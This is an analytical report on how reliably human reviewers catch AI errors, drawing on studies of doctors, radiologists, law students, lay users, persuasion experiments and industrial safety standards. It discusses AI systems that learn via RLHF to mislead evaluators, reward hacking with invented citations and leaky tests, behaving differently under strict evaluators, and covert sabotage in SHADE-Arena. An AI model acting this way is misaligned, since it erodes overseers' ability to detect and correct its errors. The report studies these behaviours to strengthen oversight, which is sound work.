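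| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. But the product was fictitious, and the table compares accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after correct ones. Radiologists reading alone might have scored below 80%, in which case part of the fall came from losing helpful advice.

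Later studies used real language models, which can argue for a diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7.

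The 14 points are an average over six cases, three of which contained no planted error. If the errors did not affect those three, the whole fall came from the other three and must have been about 28 points there. A similar calculation gives a rough miss rate. Physicians in the group with planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they also scored 90.5% on their clean cases, their accuracy on the flawed ones was

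2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%,

so they chose a wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the flawed cases.

The rate was probably higher among those who read the errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician. If the others did as well as the group with error-free advice, those who looked at a flawed recommendation got the diagnosis right about half the time. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

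A planted error may also differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's unaltered answers, including its mistakes, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with images. One group worked without GPT-4, and the others saw its diagnosis in one of three formats. The ranges in the table cover answers with correct and incorrect explanations.

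| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the top one | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw a nearly bare diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, so the reasoning seems mainly to have helped radiologists accept right answers. The estimates also rest on few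 errors, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong diagnosis might also have reached it without GPT-4.

### People without professional training

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether online workers could correct GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from reading comprehension to graduate-level science. They paid particular attention to the 122 questions on which the model was least confident, the ones a company would most want a person to check. The model's main answer was wrong on 76 of these. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

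When the model's main answer was right, its suggestions raised participants' accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, participants still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They probably adopted a wrong suggestion a little under half the time, because 22% of those who took a suggestion on these questions got the right answer, presumably from the model's second choice.

The suggestions did not make people worse on these questions. Participants got 24.6% of them right with the suggestions and 19.3% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the misses happened because the questions were too hard for the people checking them. On the larger test set, the model was wrong on 31.1% of questions. Only about three in ten of those (8.9% of all questions) were ones that most unaided participants got right.

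A reviewer doesn't always need to know the right answer to stop a wrong one, however. A doctor who suspects a dose is wrong can ask a pharmacist before prescribing it. If a trial measures only final accuracy, someone who rejects a wrong answer and guesses another wrong one counts as a failure, even though they noticed a problem. A trial meant to support a filter claim should therefore let participants refuse an answer without replacing it, and record how often they do.

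Xu and colleagues also had people read transcripts of AI assistants and judge whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In some, the assistant tried to manipulate a user, for instance into clicking a suspicious link. The raters' majority verdict was right on 83.3% of these, slightly better than GPT-5-mini. On transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage that Anthropic also uses, the majority was right on only 42.2%. About two-thirds of the SHADE-Arena transcripts in the full set contained sabotage, so someone who called all of them suspicious would have done much better. People recognised patterns familiar from everyday fraud but tended to miss sabotage within routine operations, such as a wrong amount in a payment. The raters were laypeople, so a company's own engineers might do better, but a company whose safety case relies on employees to notice sabotage should test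 them on subtle examples.

Patients at home have to judge medical answers without a doctor's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read descriptions of symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them, and chose a response ranging from self-care to an ambulance. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the group without chatbots. All groups chose the right response in roughly 43% of cases.

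In the conversations, users did little to separate the chatbots' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If every condition they listed came from the chatbot, users kept about 69% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones.

Users also contributed to the chatbots' mistakes. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information needed for a correct answer. An error rate measured on complete case descriptions therefore doesn't apply to patients who write their own. A few users found ways to check the chatbot's suggestions. One appears to have held back some information and used it later to test them. Another was reassured because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

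### Reviewers who caught most mistakes

Reviewers did much better in a study of court work. When someone fails to respond to a debt claim, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Court staff in Los Angeles must then check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks seven of these requirements and links its findings to highlighted passages in the filings. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and about a quarter faster.

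The assisted students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. This is weighty evidence for a filter claim because the mistakes were the model's own, the documents came from real cases, and a randomly assigned group did the same work without AI. Some overreliance remained, as assisted students in a few cases accepted a mistake about a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was wrong about 7.3% of the time, and students using it were wrong about 6.3% of the time. If the students corrected more than half of its mistakes, they must also have overturned enough correct recommendations to lose most of the gain. A filter claim can hold despite such false alarms, but in a hospital they would mean delays and rejected sound advice.

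The assistant could make a mistake in two directions, by flagging a sound claim or by passing a defective one. Only the latter lets an unjust judgment through, and the count of caught mistakes combines the two. The most useful further evidence is the number of defective claims that students rejected, whatever the assistant had recommended:

| Type of defect | Rejected with the assistant | Rejected without it |
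|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented the judgment | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Should have reduced the amount | 17 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Address missing or unsupported | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |

The study gives no evidence that the assistant made students worse at finding defects, and it probably helped them find wrong amounts. But missing two of 11 serious defects is compatible with a true miss rate of 5% or 50%. A safety case could therefore cite the study to show that good review is possible, but it would still need its own measurement.

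### What raises or lowers the miss rate

Expertise helps, but experienced people still follow wrong AI output. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists gave a correct rating after a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But the radiologists who followed up to 80% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, participants trained in the use of AI still made such errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced them.

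Ease of checking seems to matter at least as much. The law students could compare a claimed payment date with a highlighted sentence in seconds. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues review, source citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader anything to check it against.

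Evidence from medical imaging also suggests that explaining an AI's output does little by itself to help reviewers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a study in which clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a systematically biased AI. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them.

Xu and colleagues plausibly explain when a suggestion helps. It can point a reader to the right passage in a long text, where confirming an answer takes much less work than finding it. But on a tedious logic puzzle, checking the suggestion takes as long as solving the puzzle, and people may accept the suggestion unchecked to avoid the work.

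People also differ in how they work with the same answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people while they ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers planted errors in the model's answers and told it to defend them. On some tasks, participants who let few errors through read the task carefully before using the model and tended to edit any text they copied. Those who let many through pasted whole paragraphs. Some hesitated, questioned the model and then accepted its answer. Asking a model whether it is sure is a poor check if the reply comes from the same source as the error. The next section discusses this lack of independence.

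Time limits probably raise the miss rate, because checking is usually the easiest part of the work to skip. Worledge and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment at the Los Angeles court and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The court had granted all six. Its staff spent about four minutes on a case, without AI and without the explicit checklist that the students had. Unaided students missed three of 11 such defects. Six cases are very few, and time was only one of the differences between the court and the students, but it would be unsafe to assume that the students' miss rate applied to the court.

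Reviewers are also likely to miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Errors in AI output can be much rarer than that. If one treatment plan in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose and a doctor signs 20 plans a day, the doctor meets such a dose about once every 50 working days. The doctor finds nothing in the checks between, so has little reason to keep looking carefully.

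Better models make errors rarer, which may make reviewers worse at catching them. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, if they occur mostly in cases that people find difficult too. A better model can still be safer overall. Suppose reviewers miss half of a model's errors, and a new model makes a tenth as many. Even if reviewers now miss every one, the number that gets through falls by 80%. But all of that improvement comes from the model, and the safety case can no longer claim any credit for the reviewers. This calculation covers only accidental errors, not sabotage.

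### Errors that people passed on in practice

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing court decisions that a language model invented. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a 2023 brief with six such citations, and Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for similar filings. An invented citation should be among the easiest errors to catch, since a lawyer only has to look up the case. These filings show that professionals may not check AI output even when they have the knowledge, the tools and a strong personal incentive to do so.

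Known court cases involving invented citations don't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers found and deleted before filing. The list also leaves out any that both the court and the other side overlooked. A lawyer who never opened the cited cases has failed at coverage, which is a different failure from reading them and missing the error. A firm could fix the coverage failure by requiring a record that someone opened each case, but that would do little to stop lawyers from missing errors in the cases they read.

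Broader collections of incidents have similar limits. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as overreliance when all three agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such incidents has risen as AI use has spread. Their share of all reported incidents has remained substantial over the past decade, which is a good reason to take the hazard seriously. But the database contains failures and no successful checks, so we can't use it to estimate how often people catch errors.

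An older medical study comes closer to measuring how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work, because it started from wrong outputs. Machines that record a heart's electrical activity often print an automatic diagnosis. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The result may not apply to a page of fluent advice, because the machine gave a short label that clinicians could compare with the recording in front of them. But a hospital could study its AI assistant in the same way, by collecting plans now known to be wrong and finding out what the doctors did with each.

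### From planted errors to ordinary work and stronger models

Several features of experiments with planted errors probably make reviewers look better than they are. Participants know they are in a study. They also see far more errors than they would at work (up to half of all recommendations in the trial by Qazi and colleagues). And a doctor has a fair chance of spotting an error planted in an easy case, whereas a model's own errors may cluster in hard cases.

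Other features of experiments make reviewers look worse than they would in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. By contrast, a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again or wait a day to see whether the treatment works. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so some may put in less effort. Researchers can also make errors unusually persuasive, as Liu and colleagues did by telling their model to defend its false claims.

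Nobody has measured how far these influences cancel out. The court audit suggests that review can be much worse in ordinary work than in an experiment, while the study of heart diagnoses found a miss rate at the low end of the experimental range. A developer should therefore not copy a miss rate from a published trial into a safety case. The trials still justify some scepticism about low miss rates. A claim that busy doctors will miss only 1% of an assistant's diagnostic errors would need very good evidence, since no study here has found a rate close to that.

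Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer chatbots would probably suggest fewer wrong conditions. That would help patients even if they remained just as poor at choosing between suggestions. A follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw an accuracy rating for each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the answers alone. So physicians without the ratings still had room to improve at judging a newer model's answers, although the researchers, not the model, introduced the errors.

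Studies of natural errors will become harder as models improve. If one plan in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, a hospital would have to follow about 200,000 plans to observe 200 such errors. Developers will probably have to keep planting errors, and the results will be more useful if these resemble the current model's own mistakes and are rare enough that doctors don't come to expect them.

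## Whether the reviewer's judgment is independent of the model

A reviewer is useful as a filter only to the extent that they fail for different reasons than the model. A miss rate from a trial with planted errors is a good guide to ordinary work only if reviewers are about equally likely to miss the model's own errors, and they may miss those much more often. For example, if a doctor and an AI assistant both learned a dose from a guideline that has since changed, the doctor will catch a misplaced decimal point but approve every dose that follows the old guideline.

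The old guideline creates dependence before the doctor sees any output, and the review itself can create more in four ways. Someone judging a safety case can ask the developer for the result of the test in each row.

| How the reviewer loses independence | Test | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the model's answer first | Give similar reviewers the same cases, some before and some after they record their own judgment | More misses when the answer comes first |
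| Has only the model's account of the facts | Remove a crucial fact from the model's summary but leave it in the original record | Reviewers approve the output without opening the record |
| Checks with the same or a similar model | Run the checking model on the first model's own errors and on comparable errors from elsewhere | It misses more of the first model's errors |
| Hears the model argue its case | Present the same wrong answers bare and with the model's full argument | More misses with the argument |

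### Independence belongs to a pair

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a person or organisation can be independent only in relation to a particular model. The paper is about software security, where one family of models may now write code, defend it and search it for flaws. Standards for checking software have long relied on a separate organisation to do the checking. But two separate companies can license the same model, or train their own on the same public code, and so overlook the same flaws.

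People share blind spots too. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. That is a good reason to doubt that a second doctor doubles the protection. For oversight of AI, however, what matters is how much the person's blind spots overlap with the model's. Ghanem expects this overlap to be smaller than the overlap between two models, since people and models learn in different ways from different material, but treats it as something to measure for each pairing of reviewer and model.

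Ghanem also argues that reviewers become less independent with exposure to the model. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view adopts some of its assumptions, and a reviewer who monitors a reliable system gradually stops checking. In one experiment the paper cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

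To measure independence, Ghanem proposes a ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the model's own errors / miss rate on errors from elsewhere.

Suppose doctors miss 50% of the assistant's own dosing errors but only 20% of those a pharmacist has planted. The ratio of these miss rates, ρ, is then 2.5, and a safety case that relied on the planted errors would understate the number of wrong doses that get through by the same factor. A ρ of 1 indicates independence. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each type of error and again whenever the model changes.

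The ratio can mislead if a safety case reports it alone. If reading the assistant's plan first makes doctors less careful about everything, they might miss 60% of both kinds of error. The ratio would then be 1, even though the doctors had become much worse at checking. A high ratio is ambiguous too, since the model's errors may be harder to spot than the pharmacist's. Reporting both miss rates alongside the ratio is therefore better. Ghanem's paper contains no new experiment. It hypothesizes, without testing, that ρ is higher when reviewers see the machine's verdict first.

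### Following an adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people stop following a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. In the two conditions shown below, it argued for the correct answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

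The table gives the share who adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

| Participant's initial confidence | Feedback after each conversation | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (21–23%) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low (21–23%) | No | 90% | 89% |
| High (95%) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High (95%) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). The low-confidence figures look worse than they are, because about 40% of those participants would have switched by guessing again, and the model was right on the fifth question about half the time. Neither explanation applies to the high-confidence participants, who began with a correct answer. The model argued for the wrong one, and nearly half of those who had received only bad advice and no feedback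 switched to it.

All of them had committed to an answer before they heard the model's. Ghanem recommends this precaution, and it probably protects the first judgment, but the participants could still change their minds afterwards. If a hospital makes doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the assistant's, its safety case should also report how many correct diagnoses the doctors then abandoned.

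The results also cast some doubt on the idea that reviewers' independence erodes gradually. Participants' trust in the model was high from the first conversation and rose little after that, and they lost it only when feedback proved the model wrong. Five short conversations can't show what happens over months of use, but a hospital should not assume that new users start out as independent reviewers.

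In the last experiment, which gave everyone feedback, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%, including conversations where they had agreed from the start. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer to the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people and the human advisers persuaded 33%. The human advisers were amateurs who often knew little about the question, so a knowledgeable colleague might have done as well as GPT-5. Still, a reviewer used to catching weak arguments from colleagues may be poorly prepared for a model that can defend a wrong answer fluently.

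People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it. Hardly any described themselves as advanced, so this finding shouldn't be extended to senior doctors. Most participants were students, and nobody paid them for accuracy. The model was instructed to change their minds, unlike an ordinary assistant, so the percentages are more relevant to sabotage, or to a product designed to sell something, than to everyday mistakes.

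### Persuasion by volume

Jones and colleagues also ran a version of the persuasion test listed in the table of tests. Among participants who received only a one-line hint with the model's answer, 17% replaced a correct answer they had held confidently with a wrong one. Among those who talked with the model, 42% did, so most of the effect evidently came from the model's argument rather than from seeing its answer.

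*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests why. It analysed 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy, with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. The debaters' disadvantage remained after they practised against the AI, but disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed.

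The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). A reviewer who has time to check three claims would leave most of a 37-claim answer unchecked, and may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

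When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That offers some reassurance where decisions take months, as in much of government, but very little where a doctor prescribes within minutes. People also acted on what the AI told them. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

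Warning people probably doesn't protect them enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told shoppers that a chatbot would promote certain products and labelled these as sponsored. They still chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, only slightly less often than without the warning. Some may have liked the product anyway, so the figure is not an error rate. Even so, a notice that the medical assistant can be wrong deserves little credit unless a trial shows that doctors catch more errors with the notice than without it.

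### Second-hand facts and second models

Suppose a doctor knows a patient only through the assistant's summary, and the summary leaves out kidney disease. If the assistant then recommends a normal dose, it will look right. The doctor can check it against every line on the screen without finding anything wrong, because the check only tests whether the assistant's recommendation is consistent with its own summary.

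False second-hand information can mislead AI reviewers even when they have the original. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models examine code for security flaws, with notes that supposedly came from an analysis program. Notes that falsely stated a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely stated a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Busy people may well do the same, since a reassuring note gives them no reason to look. A summary that reads "no relevant allergies" therefore needs more checking than one that lists an allergy.

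A second model can help the reviewer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and let them look up anything they liked. Those who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. Web searches probably did not help because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so a seemingly separate source often repeated the same mistake. Some participants checked everything and others nothing, so the people who consulted a second AI may also have been more careful in general.

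The benefit of a second AI could shrink as models improve. Ghanem cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable. In another study Ghanem cites, researchers combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the gain in reliability they would have seen if the programs had failed independently.

A checking model can also lose its independence if it sees other models' answers before it judges. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models revised their answers after seeing those of other models. On a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly an answer endorsed a particular falsehood, they averaged 0.33 when all the other answers were wrong and 0.14 when they saw none. The result can also depend on which model does the checking. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 93 failures among answers to 400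 test items, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 among the same answers. Some flags were mistaken, so the stricter checker was not necessarily the better one. A safety case that counts an AI check should name the model, state what it sees before it judges, and report how often it misses errors made by the model it checks.

### Errors that training selects

Reviewers can learn to catch a model's unintentional errors, because the model keeps making them in the same way whether or not anybody notices. A doctor who has seen an AI assistant confuse two similar drug names knows to check for that mistake. This learning stops working if the developer trains the model on reviewers' approval, because training then rewards any output they approve, including errors they miss.

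Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers miss 10% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. Their overall miss rate is 45%. If training eliminates the errors that reviewers reject, then out of every 100 errors 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain. Reviewers will miss

(5 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.80) / 45 ≈ 72%

of these. The reviewers are as careful as before, and the model needs no intention to deceive anyone. If correct answers replace the other 55 errors, patients are still better off, because about 33 errors now get through instead of 45. If more errors of the kind that pass review replace them, about 72 get through.

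Which of these happens depends partly on whether the model is able to learn the right answers. This was the central issue in a dispute about an early experiment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. The experiment used small, long-outdated models and automatic rewards meant to imitate human judges. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but time-pressed evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers afterwards. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for questions about a long story (with a reward based on general human preferences) and from 29.6% to 47.9% for computer programs.

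In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. The automatic judge that supplied the reward didn't see the story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right, and the model had little else to learn. When the researchers supplied the full story and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained the model in only one of the three set-ups. Their criticism is serious enough that no safety case should use the 2024 percentages. It also shows that training with a judge who lacks the facts can teach a model to argue plausibly without being correct.

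Newer studies support the general mechanism. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, and on a shopping benchmark it also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding models trained with automatic tests that some wrong programs could pass. Researchers inspected 2,821 suspect programs that had earned rewards for one family of models and found that about half were wrong. The same wrong programs had appeared before training, so training seems to have selected existing errors rather than taught new ones, as in the example above. Doubling the length of training did not make the problem grow.

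Selection can also make the signs that reviewers rely on less reliable. Source citations have helped people reject wrong answers, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented citations as a case where a model does well because its answers look sourced, and warns that standard evaluations can miss the problem. Reviewers might also learn to distrust flattery, because it was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But GPT-5 used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5, and made misleading statements more often when arguing for a wrong answer (84% against 66%).

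A model may also behave differently depending on who it expects to judge its work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained a model with labels that described its evaluator. The model agreed with false claims less often when the label implied a strict evaluator and more often when it implied a lenient one. Because the training taught the model to respond to these labels, the result shows only that the behaviour is possible. But if a model can recognise a trial, the miss rate measured in that trial may not apply on an ordinary ward.

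Reviewers can't be expected to notice when a model's errors change from honest mistakes to errors selected by training. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants who had talked with a model that got the first four questions wrong rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations. A safety case should therefore state whether training uses reviewers' decisions or a model that imitates them. If it does, the developer needs to measure the miss rate again for each new version of the model, preferably with reviewers whose decisions were never used in training.

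### When people know something the model does not

In most of these experiments, participants knew little about the subject, had little to lose, and often had no way to look anything up. Many real reviewers are better placed. An electrician can use a meter to test whether a wire is live before touching it, and the reading doesn't depend on what the model said. A patient may remember an allergic reaction that appears in no record.

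Jones and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Participants who were right and very confident were harder to persuade than those who were right but unsure, though confidence protected people who were wrong much less. Feedback from outside the conversation also made a large difference, and contact with physical facts is a form of feedback. But confidence alone is a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

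Having a stake in the result helps less than one might expect. It gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to do so or ensure that they will, as the cases of the patient at home and the lawyers who filed invented citations show.

Outside information keeps a reviewer independent if it reaches them without passing through the model, they look at it before acting, and it would look different if the model were wrong. An allergy bracelet meets all three conditions for a drug the patient can't tolerate, but it would not reveal a tenfold overdose. The clinicians who accepted false heart diagnoses had outside information at hand, which shows that having it is not enough. Information that bypasses the model when the safety case is completed may also stop doing so later. If a hospital later lets the assistant write its patient records, the doctors lose those records as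 an independent source, even though they still open every one.

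## How much risk reduction to claim for human review

A safety case that relies on human review has to state how much the review reduces the risk. Process plants, carmakers and the US military already have cautious rules for this. A chemical plant can usually claim at most a tenfold reduction for an operator who answers an alarm. Review of AI output will often justify a smaller claim. If doctors examine 60% of an assistant's treatment plans and miss 30% of the dangerous errors in them, they reduce the number of dangerous errors that reach patients by a factor of only 1.7.

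### The tenfold limit in process plants

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots often estimate risk with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose the level gauge on a petrol tank fails once every ten years, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The expected number of overflows a year is then

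0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000 years.

The operator in this example is credited with a tenfold risk reduction. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects such sites, allows larger claims but sets stricter requirements for them. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm credited with reducing the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. If a company claims more than ten, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system, and the whole chain has to meet a separate engineering standard. Elsewhere HSE lists a failure rate of one in ten demands as typical for operator action and one in 100 as the best anyone should claim.

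The credit also depends on what first went wrong. British regulators and industry wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot and exploded. Its most cautious method gives the operator no credit if the initial fault lay in the control system, because the operator is part of that system. A less cautious method allows credit for one further layer of protection, which can be assumed to reduce the risk by at most a factor of ten, if the company can show that that layer is sufficiently independent of the fault. For example, the operator who normally fills the tank may still earn credit for responding to a separate high-level alarm if a gauge fails, but may earn none if the initial fault was that they forgot to stop the filling.

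A doctor can be in the same position as the forgetful operator. If the doctor types the wrong body weight into the assistant and then checks the recommended dose against that weight, the dose will look right, so a safety case can claim no credit for the check against this error. Slides from HSE (2016) describe independence between an operator's tasks as "problematic" to demonstrate, because the same person runs the process and responds when it goes wrong.

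Even a tenfold reduction is probably too much to claim by default for people who review AI output. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but a wrong dose looks much like a right one, so the doctor has to notice the error before responding to it. The experiments described earlier found miss rates from about a quarter to about four-fifths, which correspond to risk reductions by factors of about 4 and 1.25 if people review every output.

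### Drivers and military operators

Carmakers give credit for human control through ISO 26262, their standard for the safety of electronic systems. They rate each hazard by its severity, by how often drivers are in situations where it matters, and by its controllability, meaning people's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. For a potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving, the level is B if drivers can control it simply, C if they can normally control it, and D if they can hardly control it or not at all. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the definition of the middle controllability rating, which is that at least 90% of drivers can usually avoid harm. This means at most one in ten fails to, the same figure as in process plants.

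A study published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applies these ratings to systems that keep a car in its lane. It covers cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. With an attentive driver, four of the five hazards identified, including an unexpected shutdown of the system, needed only level B. Because of reports that drivers misused such systems, the study also considers inattentive drivers, and with them all four hazards rose to level D. The fifth hazard, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, was at level D in both cases.

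So the difference between B and D is the credit for an attentive driver. A carmaker can't claim that credit just by telling drivers to pay attention. NHTSA's study allows the credit for systems designed to keep the driver engaged. A company that wants credit for attentive doctors should likewise have to show what keeps them attentive.

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, grades software into five categories by how much control it has. The table shows how much checking each category requires if a failure could kill someone.

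| Category | What the software does | What developers must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured chance for anyone to intervene safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | Requirements, architecture and design |
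| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Provides no information that matters for safety | Nothing further |

Categories 1 to 4 also require in-depth safety testing at this severity. Having a human make the decision can therefore reduce the amount of analysis, but software that gives safety information always needs testing.

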